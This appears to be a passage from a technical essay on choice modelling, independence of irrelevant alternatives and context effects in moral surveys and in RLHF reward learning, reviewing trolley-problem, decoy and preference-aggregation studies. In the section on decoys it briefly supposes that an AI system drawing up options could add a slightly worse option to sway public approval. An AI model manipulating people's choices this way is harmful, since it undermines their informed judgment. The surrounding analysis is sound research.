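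The analyst has to decide which options belong in the same nest. This is easy for two buses but harder for two ways of saving the same five people, one that redirects a train and one that pushes a man in front of it. The result is the same, but many people see the acts as quite different. Grouping options by result will produce different forecasts from grouping them by kind of act.

Mixed logit and latent class models instead let the weights vary between people. Each person's choices may still satisfy IIA even though the population's do not. Suppose that 62.5 per cent of people choose plan A over plan B nine times out of ten, and that the rest choose B nine times out of ten. Together they choose A 60 per cent of the time, as before. When A′ is added, the first group mostly splits between A and A′, while the second mostly stays with B. Applying the logit formula to each group and combining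 the results gives 33 per cent for A, 33 for A′ and 34 for B. If 60 per cent of people never chose B and the other 40 per cent always did, the shares would be exactly 30, 30 and 40.

So a forecast about a new option depends on why people split 60 to 40. If they disagree with one another, the new school plan takes votes mainly from the old one. If they all have the same weights but are individually unsure, the new plan takes votes from both existing options in the logit model. But an undecided person would still see that the two school plans are the same, so the analyst also needs to include a random liking for the school that applies to both plans. Neither kind of model guarantees a good forecast. Train's models of the BART railway still overpredicted the use of public transport when he relaxed IIA.

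### What pairs of options cannot show

Choices between pairs can contradict the logit model. If people prefer A to B by 60 to 40 and B to C by 60 to 40, the odds multiply to 2.25, so the model requires 69 per cent to prefer A to C. If respondents instead split evenly between A and C, the model does not fit their choices.

But choices between pairs don't show what people do when a third option is present. In the rescue example, people divide 60 to 40 between A and B, 60 to 40 between A′ and B, and evenly between A and A′. The ordinary logit model fits all three results perfectly, and so does a model with two groups of people who are completely certain. But when all three plans are available, the first model predicts that 25 per cent of people will choose B, and the second predicts 40 per cent. Every decision in the Moral Machine was a choice between two outcomes, so even a perfect fit to those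 choices could not show which kind of prediction is right. The kidney study and most reward models for chatbots have the same limitation.

To test IIA for a new option, researchers have to vary the choice set. Seshadri and Ugander trace the history of such tests. Luce roughly estimated that comparing the odds in a two-option set and a three-option set would take thousands of choices. McFadden, Tye and Train published the first formal test in 1977, and statisticians later found it biased. The best-known later tests compare the model's weights when estimated with and without one of the options. In simulations, these tests often rejected IIA in data that a logit model had generated, even with extremely large samples, and often failed to reject it in data from other models.

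Seshadri and Ugander then proved that part of the difficulty is unavoidable. Any test able to detect every violation of a given size needs a number of choices that grows at least exponentially with the number of options. This is because a violation might occur in any choice set, and twenty options form 190 pairs but more than a million sets of two or more. If the researcher cares only about pairs, their lower limit on the number of choices needed grows only in proportion to the number of options.

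This makes testing much more practical for some AI systems than for others. The designers of a car that will choose among three or four paths can run a survey with three or four paths. But nobody can check every choice set that a planning system might put together from hundreds of possible actions, so researchers would have to look for particular violations they have reason to expect.

### Context effects and regularity

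Nested and mixed logit models let people disagree and let options resemble each other, but they still assume that an option's value to a given person doesn't depend on what else is on offer. Context effects, which are systematic changes in the choice between two options caused by a third, can violate this assumption too.

In *The elusiveness of context effects in decision making*, Spektor, Bhatia and Gluth describe the three context effects that psychologists have studied most. Suppose plan A has a 40 per cent chance of saving 25 people and plan B has a 30 per cent chance of saving 33.

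| Effect | Example of a third plan | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity | 42% chance of saving 24 people | It resembles A and takes choices mainly from A |
| Attraction | 40% chance of saving 22 people | It is clearly worse than A but not clearly worse than B, and A gains |
| Compromise | 20% chance of saving 50 people | It is more extreme than B, so B is now in the middle and gains |

All three contradict IIA. The similarity effect is the easiest to accommodate, since it is a milder version of the near-duplicate problem, and nested and mixed logit models can reproduce it. The attraction and compromise effects can go further and break a weaker condition called regularity, which requires that adding an option never makes people more likely to choose one that was already there:

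$$P(i \mid C \cup \{k\}) \le P(i \mid C).$$

Every random utility model with fixed values satisfies regularity, which means that adding an option never raises the share of people who choose an existing one. A person who chooses $i$ from the larger set values it above everything else in that set, so they would also have chosen it from the smaller set. This holds for each person, so it holds for any mixture of people. If adding a clearly inferior plan raised A's share from 50 to 55 per cent, no choice of nests or distribution of weights could reproduce the result. The modeller would have to let a plan's value depend on which other plans are offered.

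Designers of an AI system meant to choose as people would must then decide which list of options to use. Software often discards clearly inferior options before comparing the rest. If the attraction effect is at work, people who saw the full list might favour A, while those who saw the shortened list might favour B. Whether this dependence on the list is a mistake is a separate question.

The attraction effect may not be very general. *A registered report on presentation factors that influence the attraction effect* (Hasan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reviews experiments in which it did not appear. In one, Frederick, Lee and Baskin offered people pictures of fruit, with a mouldy apple or a bruised orange as the inferior option. In another, by a different team, people chose between films. Spektor and colleagues report that merely swapping the rows and columns of a table of options can reverse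 the compromise effect and almost eliminate the attraction effect. Tight deadlines also weaken both effects.

Hasan and colleagues fixed their methods in advance and systematically varied how they presented the options. They found the attraction effect throughout. The layout of the table made no difference to its strength in their experiment, but the order of the options did, and so did whether people saw numbers or graphs. A moral survey that uses a table of numbers may therefore produce stronger or weaker context effects than a decision in which people see photographs or read a case file.

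### Adding options to the footbridge case

Philosophers and psychologists often study a case in which a runaway train will kill several people unless somebody stops it by pushing a heavy man off a footbridge into its path, which kills him. Most people think pushing him is wrong, although most approve of diverting the train onto a side track where it will kill one person. The philosopher Peter Unger predicted in 1996 that people would prefer sacrificing the heavy man to doing nothing if the case included more ways of intervening.

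Wiegmann and Meyer (2015) tested this prediction online in *When killing the heavy man seems right*. Their first experiment used Unger's wording, in which the heavy man is on remote-controlled roller skates. With two options, 83 per cent of participants chose to send him in front of the train. With four options, 60 people chose to send him and 6 chose to do nothing, so 91 per cent of those who chose either of these options sent him. The difference was not statistically significant, perhaps because so many participants had chosen to send him when there were only two options.

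The second experiment used a more neutral description, with nine railway workers in danger. One group of participants could push the man or do nothing. Another group had the same two options plus four more, which would kill two, three, four or five people.

| Choice | Two options | Six options |
|---|---|---|
| Push the heavy man (1 dies) | 46 people (56%) | 45 people (52%) |
| One of the four added options (2 to 5 die) | – | 26 people (30%) |
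| Do nothing (9 die) | 36 people (44%) | 15 people (17%) |

The odds of pushing over doing nothing rose from 1.3:1 to 3:1. The increase was statistically significant, so it directly violates IIA in a moral choice. A logit model estimated from the first group would have predicted that the added options would take the same proportion from pushing and from doing nothing, but they took almost everything from doing nothing.

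This could happen without anybody changing their mind, because some people may refuse to push a man to his death but be willing to divert a train. They would do nothing when pushing is the only alternative, but choose one of the switches when there are six options. In a third group, whose only way to intervene was to divert the train onto a track with five workers, 86 per cent chose to do so. The share who chose to push did not rise with six options either, so regularity held. A mixed logit model could therefore explain these results if its attributes distinguished pushing from diverting.

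The third experiment is harder to explain in that way. Each participant judged both the two-option and the six-option case, in random order. In the two-option case, 29 per cent said that the man should be pushed if they judged that case first, compared with 74 per cent if they judged it second. Both groups answered the same question about the same two options, so fixed preferences cannot explain the gap. Seeing the longer list first affected their judgments, perhaps because some participants wanted to be consistent with their first answer.

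Shallow, Iliev and Medin (2011) had earlier found an effect in the opposite direction in *Trolley problems in context*. They divided 168 students at Northwestern University into five groups, each reading about a different set of options. In every set, doing nothing would let five people die. Pushing a man would kill one person, and diverting the train would kill either two or four. The students rated their approval of each option from −3 to +3, with no neutral point. The table gives the percentage who approved.

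| Options shown | Students | Approve of pushing | Approve of diverting | Approve of doing nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push or do nothing | 43 | 26% | – | 58% |
| Divert (2 die) or do nothing | 42 | – | 79% | 43% |
| Divert (4 die) or do nothing | 19 | – | 68% | 63% |
| Push, divert (2 die) or do nothing | 43 | 12% | 23% | 74% |
| Push, divert (4 die) or do nothing | 21 | 38% | 38% | 33% |

The last two rows differ only in the number of deaths from diverting the train. With two deaths, approval was 12 per cent for pushing and 74 per cent for doing nothing. With four deaths, it was 38 per cent for pushing and 33 per cent for doing nothing. The differences in average ratings were statistically significant for both options. Shallow and colleagues interpret them as a similarity effect. On their account, diverting the train at a cost of two lives is close to pushing, in both the harm done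 and the number saved, so it draws approval from pushing. Diverting it at a cost of four lives is closer to doing nothing, so it draws approval from that option instead.

Approval of diverting the train to kill two people changed the most, falling from 79 to 23 per cent when pushing was also possible. One reason might be that students no longer saw those two deaths as necessary, since an option with one death was available. But if they had simply begun to pay more attention to the number of deaths, pushing should have become more acceptable, and it became less so.

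This experiment is weaker evidence about IIA than Wiegmann and Meyer's. The students rated each option separately and could approve of all of them or none, so there are no choice probabilities to compare. One group had only 19 students and another 21. Shallow and colleagues also describe an experiment by Huebner and Hauser in which people made choices. It added a second side track, also with one person on it, to the ordinary switch case. The logit model would predict that more people divert the train, and a model that treated the side tracks as duplicates would predict no change. But fewer people chose to act, possibly because they did not want to decide which of the two people on the side tracks should die.

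A designer cannot correct for these effects with a simple adjustment. Extra ways of intervening made pushing more popular relative to doing nothing in Wiegmann and Meyer's experiment, but adding a switch that would kill two people made it less popular in Shallow and colleagues' experiment. The two studies used different measures and different sets of options, and nobody has worked out which difference matters. Seshadri and Ugander similarly warn that violations of IIA in choice experiments often conflict in direction and size, so results from a few small sets of options are poor predictors of choices from larger ones.

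### Decoys in moral choices

Hao and Lewis (2024), in *Ethical choice reversals*, looked for the attraction effect in individual people. They showed each participant the same two main options, A and B, twice. Each time they added a third option, called a decoy, which was clearly worse than A in one case and clearly worse than B in the other. The experiments could not test regularity because there were always three options. They do test IIA, because in a logit model the third option's features don't affect the odds between the other two.

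In the first experiment, the researchers repeated an older study by the psychologist Douglas Wedell by having 150 students choose between gambles. They then turned the gambles into rescue plans and gave these to 51 other students. After a hurricane, for example, plan A has a 40 per cent chance of saving 25 people and plan B a 30 per cent chance of saving 33. The decoy near A has a 40 per cent chance of saving 22, and the decoy near B has a 25 per cent chance of saving 33.

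Most students chose the same plan both times. Carelessness alone would cause some switching, so Hao and Lewis examined its direction. Among the pairs of questions in which a student switched between A and B, they calculated the share in which the student followed the decoy, choosing A when the decoy was near A and B when it was near B. Random switching would give a share of 0.5. For decoys worse on one attribute, the share was 0.84 for rescue plans and 0.66 for gambles, so the effect was at least as strong with lives as with money. For decoys worse on both attributes, the share was 0.76 for rescue plans and 0.57 for gambles.

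Control decoys, which were worse than both main options, gave a share of 0.33 for rescue plans, an imprecise estimate compatible with 0.5. The paper is less clear about how often students switched at all. According to the text, control decoys produced the fewest switches of the kind that follows a decoy, but an appendix table gives a rate of 16 per cent of pairs for control decoys, against 11 to 14 per cent for the real decoys. The evidence for an attraction effect therefore comes from the direction of the switches rather than their number.

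The second and third experiments used more varied dilemmas, several with attributes that aren't numerical. In the second, 475 people in the United States saw the two versions of each dilemma on different days. In the third, 456 people saw both versions in one session, among other questions meant to make them less memorable. Hao and Lewis left out two dilemmas from the second experiment and one from the third, one because of an error and the other two because too many people chose the decoy. The table shows the share of switches that followed the decoy, for decoys that were worse on one attribute.

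| Dilemma | Conflict | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivering medicine | Speed or pollution | 0.68 | 0.89 |
| Unavoidable car accident | Severity or probability of injury | 0.79 | 0.62 |
| Rescue plan | Number of lives or chance of success | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| Releasing a prisoner | Motive or risk of reoffending | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| Releasing a prisoner | Motive or age of the victim | 0.54 | 0.61 |
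| Buying a laptop | Price or treatment of workers | 0.43 | 0.93 |
| Buying boots | Price or treatment of workers | 0.24 | 0.82 |

In the last two rows, the direction of switching changes. In the second experiment, people who switched between laptops or between boots mostly moved against the decoy. Hao and Lewis suspected that people had been ignoring the price, so they widened the price differences for the third experiment. People who switched then mostly followed the decoy for both products. So the same moral conflict can produce opposite results depending on the levels the researcher picks.

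The overall effect was modest. In the second experiment, people followed a decoy that was worse on one attribute in 22 per cent of pairs and switched the other way in 15 per cent. With decoys that were worse on both attributes, the figures were 23 and 23 per cent, so there was no net effect. In the third experiment, the figures were 10 and 5 per cent for the first kind of decoy and 9 and 4 per cent for the second. About four-fifths of answers did not change, perhaps because people remembered what they had chosen earlier in the session. Moving the decoy shifted a net zero to seven people in a hundred from one main option to the other, which could decide a close question but would not overturn a large majority.

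People also disagree about which option is the inferior one. In one of the prisoner dilemmas, Hao and Lewis assumed that robbing somebody to buy medicine for a sick child is more excusable than doing it for a sick parent. For a participant who thinks the reverse, the intended decoy is better than the option it was supposed to make more attractive. Hao and Lewis simulated respondents with different rankings, based on a survey of 57 students, and reproduced much of the variation between dilemmas. Such disagreement is a particular problem for moral choices, because people don't rank motives as uniformly as they rank prices.

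Decoys could also be used deliberately. Somebody who wants the public to approve plan A could add a slightly worse version of it to the list, and so could an AI system that draws up the options. Warning people may not help much. In the third experiment, half of the participants first read an explanation of how one option can be clearly worse than another, and the explanation made no detectable difference.

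### When the new option is a compromise

The options in these experiments were mostly other ways of making the same hard choice, but a new option can also offer a way around it. To study this, Choi, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?*, built MoralAltDataset, a collection of 307 dilemmas, with 156 from film plots and 151 from scenarios that an AI agent might face. Each dilemma originally had two options, A and B, and the dataset adds two more. Option C is a compromise between A and B, and option D changes the terms of the problem, for instance by involving somebody whom A and B leave out.

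Five people judged each dilemma with all four options. The most popular answer was one of the added options in 188 of the 307 dilemmas, or 61 per cent. Compromises were more popular than the options that changed the problem. Other participants judged the same dilemmas with only A and B.

This could happen under IIA, which requires only that the odds between the original options stay the same. Suppose that 60 people in a hundred choose A and 40 choose B, and that C and D then attract 60 people between them. If the remaining 40 divide into 24 for A and 16 for B, the odds are still three to two and IIA holds. If they divide into 10 and 30, it fails. Choi and colleagues do not report the split between A and B in the two-option condition, in either the paper or its appendices, so we cannot check whether the odds changed. They do report that the values behind the chosen options changed, with wisdom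 and cooperation becoming more common in the AI dilemmas, but this would also happen under IIA, because C and D stand for different values from A and B.

The study does show that a survey with two options can leave out the answer most people would give. A model estimated from choices between A and B may predict those choices well and still be of little use once a compromise is available. To score the compromise, the model needs attributes that describe what people like about it, and a survey without compromises provides no data for estimating the weights of those attributes.

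Designers also cannot rely on an existing AI system to judge new options as people do. Choi and colleagues gave the four-option dilemmas to 15 language models. People favoured the added options in 60 per cent of dilemmas when a person had written them and 62 per cent when OpenAI's GPT-5 had. The language models chose them in 41 per cent of the dilemmas with human-written additions and 82 per cent of those with additions by GPT-5. The two sets of dilemmas were different, so authorship may not fully explain the models' gap, but people showed almost no gap between the same two sets.

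## What does a model learn from the pooled comparisons of people who disagree?

Developers train a chatbot's reward model on comparisons from many people, and the model's input usually doesn't include who made each one. The model gives every answer a single score, so when people disagree, the score is a compromise between them. Under some conditions, the answer with the highest score is one that most people like less than another answer.

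### Near-duplicate answers

*RLHF and IIA* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2024) points out that reward models assume independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), but people's choices between texts violate it because almost any text has near-equivalents. Suppose that 70 per cent of people want an informative answer and 30 per cent want a short one. If they see one answer of each kind, 70 per cent choose the informative one. If they see three informative versions and one short answer, the 70 per cent may split evenly, which gives each informative version about 23 per cent and the short answer 30 per cent.

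A logit model fits these shares by scoring the short answer $\ln(30/23.3) = 0.25$ points above each informative one. A chatbot trained on the scores would learn to give short answers, which most people like less. With $k$ versions of the majority's answer and one of the minority's, this happens whenever the majority's share of people is below $k/(k+1)$, which is 75 per cent for three versions.

Xu and colleagues tested this with the question of whether the physicist Robert Oppenheimer won a Nobel Prize. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 tended to answer it briefly and GPT-4 more informatively. GPT-4 also simulated the human judges, and was told to look for an informative answer 70 per cent of the time and a concise one 30 per cent of the time. One reward model learned from 800 choices between one GPT-3.5 answer and one GPT-4 answer, and another from 800 choices between one GPT-3.5 answer and three GPT-4 answers.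 In both cases, the simulated judges picked a GPT-4 answer about 70 per cent of the time. On 1,000 new pairs, the first reward model predicted the choice correctly about 70 per cent of the time. The second was right less than half the time and tended to score the GPT-3.5 answers higher. No people took part, so the experiment confirms the arithmetic but does not show how often human choices follow this pattern.

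Xu and colleagues consider the flaw mild in the most common procedure, in which people compare two answers at a time and developers then train the language model to earn reward. They also consider it mild in direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model. Both methods can fail when people choose from longer lists, such as when a customer-service worker picks one of several replies suggested by software. Better software puts more versions of the popular answer on the list, which splits that answer's votes further. In one simulation, 60 per cent of people preferred one kind of answer, and the original language model produced that kind 80 per cent of the time. After training on pairs, the model consistently gave the popular kind, but after training on larger sets it gave the other kind.

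Two less common methods fail even with pairs. One, inclusive learning, is meant to reproduce the spread of opinion, so that a 60 to 40 split produces answers in the same proportion. It uses the language model's probability of writing a text as that text's score, so the split makes each text of the popular kind 1.5 times as probable as each text of the other kind. If there are 10 texts of the popular kind and 100 of the other, the popular kind gets only $15/(15+100)$, or 13 per cent, of the total probability. There are more ways to word a long answer than a short one, so Xu and colleagues expect this method to favour long answers. The other method, sequence likelihood calibration, has the same defect.

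### Why pooled pairs give a Borda count

Comparing answers in pairs prevents vote-splitting but can still produce a surprising ranking. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term hidden context for anything that affects people's comparisons but is missing from the reward model's input, such as who the person was or which instructions they followed. It proves that, given unlimited comparisons of randomly chosen pairs, a reward model ranks options by their Borda count, which is the average share of comparisons that an option wins against the others. The name comes from a voting rule that gives a candidate one point each time a voter ranks another candidate below it.

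The result follows from how training sets the scores. Training minimises the total penalty, and at the minimum each option $a$ satisfies

$$\sum_{c \neq a} P_{\text{model}}(a \succ c) = \sum_{c \neq a} P_{\text{data}}(a \succ c).$$

The model reproduces each option's total wins but not necessarily the result for each pair. An option with a higher score has a better predicted result against any given rival, so ranking the options by score gives the same order as ranking them by total wins.

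For example, a hospital that is short of a drug might ask people to compare three rules for allocating it: treat the sickest first, treat those who have waited longest first, or hold a lottery. Sixty per cent rank the rules in that order. The other 40 per cent rank the longest wait first, then the lottery, then the sickest. The table shows the resulting comparisons and the predictions of a logit model fitted to them.

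| Comparison | Actual (%) | Fitted logit model (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Sickest first preferred to longest wait | 60 | 42 |
| Sickest first preferred to lottery | 60 | 78 |
| Longest wait preferred to lottery | 100 | 82 |

On average, treating the sickest first wins 60 per cent of its comparisons, the longest wait 70 per cent and the lottery 20 per cent. The longest wait therefore gets the highest score, although 60 per cent of people rank treating the sickest above both other options. The fitted model predicts that 58 per cent of people would choose the longest wait over treating the sickest, but only 40 per cent would.

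Near-duplicates can also change which answer ranks first. If the list contains four wordings of the rule to treat the sickest first, and people are indifferent between them, each wording wins 54 per cent of its comparisons, while the rule to treat whoever has waited longest wins 52 per cent. The majority's favourite now ranks first, but only because it is listed four times. This could not happen in the simulations by Xu and colleagues, which had two kinds of people and two kinds of answer, because with only two kinds of answer the one that the majority prefers always has the higher Borda count.

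People can also gain by misreporting their preferences. If the 60 per cent falsely ranked the longest wait last, it would win only 40 per cent of its comparisons and their favourite would come first. Dai and Fleisig (2024), in *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*, consider misreporting a less urgent problem for chatbots, because the number of possible answers is very large and the outcome is a set of scores instead of a single winner. A survey about a few hospital rules would be easier to manipulate.

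### Strength of preference

A model trained on pooled comparisons can also follow the majority when it arguably should not. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises American students on applying to college. Its developers ask users whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, which aids students from low-income families. Most users come from richer families and prefer other content, so the chatbot learns to leave the grant out, which badly hurts the students who need it.

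Suppose that 80 per cent of users are well off and lose one unit of benefit from reading about the grant, while the poorer 20 per cent gain ten. The average effect of including the information is $0.2 \times 10 - 0.8 \times 1 = 1.2$, but 80 per cent of the comparisons go against it. If the poorer users gained only two units, the average effect would be −0.4, and leaving out the information would be better on average. The comparisons would be the same in both cases, so no method could tell the cases apart from the comparisons alone. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved more generally that no algorithm can always recover the order of average benefits from comparisons with hidden context, even with unlimited data.

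They also found that the two orders match if people's values for each option vary around that option's average independently and in the same way for every option. Ordinary carelessness might meet this condition, but the grant example does not, because people differ far more in how they value the grant than in how they value other content.

With more than two options, a Borda count does reflect strength of preference to some extent. In effect, it replaces the value each person puts on an option with the option's percentile in that person's ranking. In the hospital example, the 40 per cent rank the longest wait and treating the sickest two places apart, while the 60 per cent rank them only one place apart, and this decides the result. But the number of places depends on which other options are on the list, and very strong feelings count for little more than fairly strong ones. Siththaranjan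 and colleagues note that this could be good or bad, since it would be dangerous for a system to serve whoever has the most extreme preferences.

### Two properties called IIA

Xu and colleagues and Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025) use "IIA" for different properties, so both are right in their objections to reward learning. Xu and colleagues object that it assumes IIA in their sense, while Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, object that it violates IIA in theirs.

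The first is Luce's property of choice probabilities, that the odds of choosing one option over another stay the same whatever else is available. Once a reward model's scores are fixed, its predictions always satisfy this property.

The second comes from the economist Kenneth Arrow and concerns rules for combining people's rankings. It requires the group's ranking of two options to depend only on how individuals rank those two. The hospital example violates this requirement. Suppose the 40 per cent kept the longest wait first but moved the lottery to last place. Nobody would have changed how they rank treating the sickest against treating the longest wait, but treating the sickest would now win 80 per cent of its comparisons and the longest wait 70 per cent, reversing their order. A finished reward model therefore gives fixed odds between two options, but people's opinions about a third can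 change which of the two scores higher after training.

Maura-Rivero and colleagues showed this with a small language model, Gemma 2 2B, and 2,048 artificial comparisons between colours. In their imaginary population, three people in five preferred blue to red. When these were the only two colours, a model trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) almost always answered blue. They then added green, which the majority ranked last and the minority ranked between red and blue. With green included, the trained model almost always answered red.

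In a moral survey, the first property matters when designers use the model to predict choices from a longer list. The second matters earlier, when they decide which options to ask about.

### What pairwise data can recover

In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) ask when a Bradley-Terry model, the two-option logit, can represent a set of comparisons. If the winning and losing answers to a given question come from independent sources, as when one program writes good answers and another separately writes bad ones, the model can represent the comparisons exactly. Conversely, one could construct a dataset of this kind for any preferences the model can represent. They suspect the model fits poorly when somebody makes the better answer by editing the worse one, because the two are then related.

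When the model does not fit, training still settles on the Bradley-Terry model closest to the data, weighting each pair by how often it appears. In the hospital example, if nobody compares the longest wait with the lottery, the two remaining results fit perfectly and treating the sickest first gets the highest score. So the ranking depends on which pairs the researcher asked people to compare. More data of the same kind do not remove the error. In a simulation with 131,072 comparisons, the predicted probabilities were off by an average of 2.8 percentage points when a Bradley-Terry model had generated the data and 6.6 points when it had not.

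Even when the model does fit, two things determine how quickly it learns to rank options correctly. One is the margin, the gap between two options' scores, since a small error is less likely to reverse a large gap. The other is connectivity, which measures how well the training comparisons cover the differences that matter in later use. Pukdee and colleagues trained reward models on 10,000 comparisons from each of four public datasets and tested them all on comparisons from UltraFeedback, one of the four.

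| Training data | Margin | Connectivity (ten-thousandths) | Accuracy on UltraFeedback (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8 |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4 |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2 |

Pukdee and colleagues attribute the lower accuracy to a mismatch of subject, since the first two datasets emphasise safety while UltraFeedback covers general requests. Four datasets are not much evidence, and PKU-SafeRLHF did slightly better than HH-RLHF with about a quarter of the connectivity. Another reward model supplied the test's correct answers, so the accuracy figures measure agreement with that model rather than with people. Still, researchers can calculate connectivity before relying on old comparisons in a new setting.

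### Modelling the disagreement

Instead of averaging over people, researchers can estimate how they differ. A latent class model assumes that there are a few groups, each with its own weights, and estimates the weights and the groups' sizes together. If group $g$ makes up a share $\pi_g$ of the population, the probability of one person's whole series of choices is

$$P(\text{choices}) = \sum_g \pi_g \prod_t P_g(\text{choice } t).$$

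The product is informative only if each person makes several choices, because the model identifies groups from which choices the same person tends to make. With one comparison per person, very different populations can produce the same data, as the two models of the school and hospital rescue did. Developers using this method therefore have to record who made each comparison.

*Computer Says I Don't Know* (Martinho, Kroesen and Chorus, 2021) applies latent class models to moral uncertainty. It treats the groups these models identify as competing moral views and uses the groups' sizes to express how uncertain an AI system should be between them. The system still needs a rule for combining the views. If it adds the groups' values together, a group that answers more consistently will have larger estimated weights, and so more influence, even if its members care no more than the others.

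Freedman's kidney exchange algorithm draws new weights for each patient-donor pair from a mixed logit with normally distributed weights. Each respondent had judged every pair of patients, so the data showed which judgments the same people tended to make. Freedman measured success by how highly each pair's weights ranked the patient who received that pair's donated kidney. In 50 simulated five-year runs, the new algorithm achieved better ranks than one with a single set of scores, without reducing the number of transplants. Some improvement was to be expected, because the algorithm chose matches using the same weights that were used to judge them. The algorithm is also unfair in one respect, because random draws can give two patients with the same description different priority.

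A third approach does not need to know who made each comparison. Siththaranjan and colleagues propose distributional preference learning, in which the reward model estimates a range of possible values for each answer instead of one score. In the simplest version, each answer has an average value $m$ and a spread $s$, and

$$P(a \succ b) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{m_a - m_b}{\sqrt{s_a^2 + s_b^2}}\right),$$

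where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A large spread suggests that the answer's value depends on something the model cannot see.

They tested this on HH-RLHF, in which some judges chose the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. For each jailbreak, a request worded to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer, they checked whether the reward model scored a harmful answer above a safe one. The last two rows of the table show results for a version of the method that estimates a probability for each of several possible values.

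| Reward model | Comparisons used | Harmful answer scored higher (%) | More helpful answer identified (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness | 52.4 | 72.6 |
| Standard | Harmlessness | 3.7 | 49.5 |
| Standard | Both | 25.1 | 68.2 |
| Distributional, average value | Both | 32.1 | 66.2 |
| Distributional, cautious value | Both | 13.4 | 66.2 |

The cautious value is the first percentile of an answer's estimated range. Using it roughly halved the rate at which harmful answers scored higher than safe ones, compared with the standard model trained on both kinds of comparison, and lowered accuracy on helpfulness by two points. This caution suits cases where one group of judges has spotted a danger. It would not help the students who need the Pell Grant, because an answer that a few people value highly and most people slightly dislike also has a large spread and a low first percentile.

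### Choosing a different voting rule

If training a reward model amounts to holding an election, developers could choose the election rule deliberately. Voting theorists judge rules by axioms, which are properties that a good rule should have. Dai and Fleisig adapt several of these axioms for reward models, which must generalize to answers and people not included in the comparisons. Under their version of unanimity, for example, if everyone in the population would value one answer above another by more than some margin, the model must score it higher by more than that margin.

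They also adapt Condorcet consistency, which requires a rule to choose any option that beats each of the others in a majority vote. But their formal definition uses the average difference in people's values, which may not match the majority's view. With the Pell Grant numbers above, their definition would require the chatbot to include the information, even though a majority would vote to leave it out.

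Maura-Rivero and colleagues prefer a rule called the maximal lottery, which picks an option at random with carefully chosen probabilities. Let $M(a,b)$ be the number of people who prefer $a$ to $b$ minus the number who prefer $b$ to $a$. A lottery $p$ is maximal if, for every other lottery $q$,

$$\sum_{a}\sum_{b} p(a)\,M(a,b)\,q(b) \ge 0.$$

This means that no other lottery would beat it on balance if people compared an option drawn from each. An option that beats every other in majority votes gets a probability of 1, so the hospital would treat the sickest first. When majority preferences form a cycle, the rule spreads the probability over several options. In an artificial population whose majorities preferred red to blue, blue to green and green to red, a language model trained to follow the rule chose each colour about a third of the time, while the model trained by RLHF settled arbitrarily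 on one.

Maura-Rivero and colleagues note that maximal lotteries are also clone-consistent, which means that adding copies of one option does not change the other options' chances of being chosen. If the list includes several wordings of the rule to treat the sickest first, those wordings share the probability that a single wording would have had.

As a simpler precaution against duplicates, Xu and colleagues suggest converting each choice from a long list into several pairwise results, though they warn that this may have its own flaws. The most obvious conversion, counting the chosen answer as beating each of the others, does not solve the problem in their example. The short answer would beat any given informative answer in 30 per cent of lists and lose to it in 23 per cent, so it would still get the higher score. Asking people to rank all four answers would work, since 70 per cent would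 put every informative answer above the short one, but ranking takes more effort.

The main drawback of maximal lotteries is that they ignore how strongly people prefer one option to another. If 80 per cent of users preferred other content, they would give the Pell Grant information no chance. When majorities conflict, a system using them must also answer the same moral question differently on different occasions. Maura-Rivero and colleagues have tested the idea only on artificial preferences about colours, and they list estimating real preferences in context as an unsolved problem.

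### Dropping the logit curve

The logit model makes a further assumption, that the probability of choosing one option over another follows the logistic curve as the gap in value grows. Econometricians have long had methods that avoid it. Kallus (2025), in *Semiparametric Preference Optimization*, adapts three of them to language models. In each,

$$P(a \succ b) = F\big(R(a) - R(b)\big),$$

where $F$ is an unknown curve that never falls as the gap grows. The methods do not assume a particular curve in advance.

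In simulations with 1,000 comparisons, all the methods did well when the true curve was logistic. As the curve became less logistic, DPO chose worse options, while the method that repeatedly re-estimated the curve by regression did best throughout. A small test on the language model Qwen3 showed a similar pattern, though two of the three new methods were less stable there. That test also used simulated choices, based on another model's scores.

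Kallus still assumes that everyone shares the same underlying values and that the noise does not depend on the options, so these methods cannot account for the disagreement in the hospital example. Everyone there prefers the longest wait to the lottery. If treating the sickest first scored higher than the longest wait, it would lead the lottery by even more, so everyone should prefer it to the lottery, but only 60 per cent do. If it scored lower than the longest wait, at most half of people should prefer it to the longest wait, but 60 per cent do. No single set of scores can produce these comparisons, whatever the shape of the curve.

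## What if respondents ignore some of the information?

The models described so far assume that respondents take account of every attribute on the screen, but many respondents ignore one or more. Choice modellers call this attribute non-attendance. For example, someone choosing between two patients may compare their ages and never read about their drinking. A logit model fitted to such answers still produces a weight for every attribute. A small weight may mean that everybody cares a little about the attribute, or that some people care a lot and others ignored it.

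### Why people leave an attribute out

Suppose a respondent's choices between kidney patients never depend on how much the patients drink. This could have several explanations, which lead to different predictions about how the respondent would choose if drinking were more prominent.

| Why the respondent ignored drinking | Likely behaviour if drinking became more prominent |
|---|---|
| They think it is irrelevant | They would still ignore it |
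| The task was too hard | They would take account of it |
| The levels were too close together, such as one drink a month and two | They would take account of larger differences |
| They refuse to hold it against a patient | They would still refuse, and might object to a system that uses it |

Colombo, Hanley and Christie (2011), in *What are the consequences of ignoring attributes in choice experiments?*, warn that if people ignore an attribute only to simplify the task, treating this as indifference makes the attribute look less valuable than it is. They also describe people with lexicographic preferences, who rank all the options by one attribute, however much the others vary. They ran their survey on protecting British habitats in two-hour workshops, where participants had time to learn about the subject and so were less likely to ignore attributes because the task was difficult.

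The decoys' effect on choices of laptops and boots changed direction when Hao and Lewis widened the price differences. This may have happened because the original prices were too close together.

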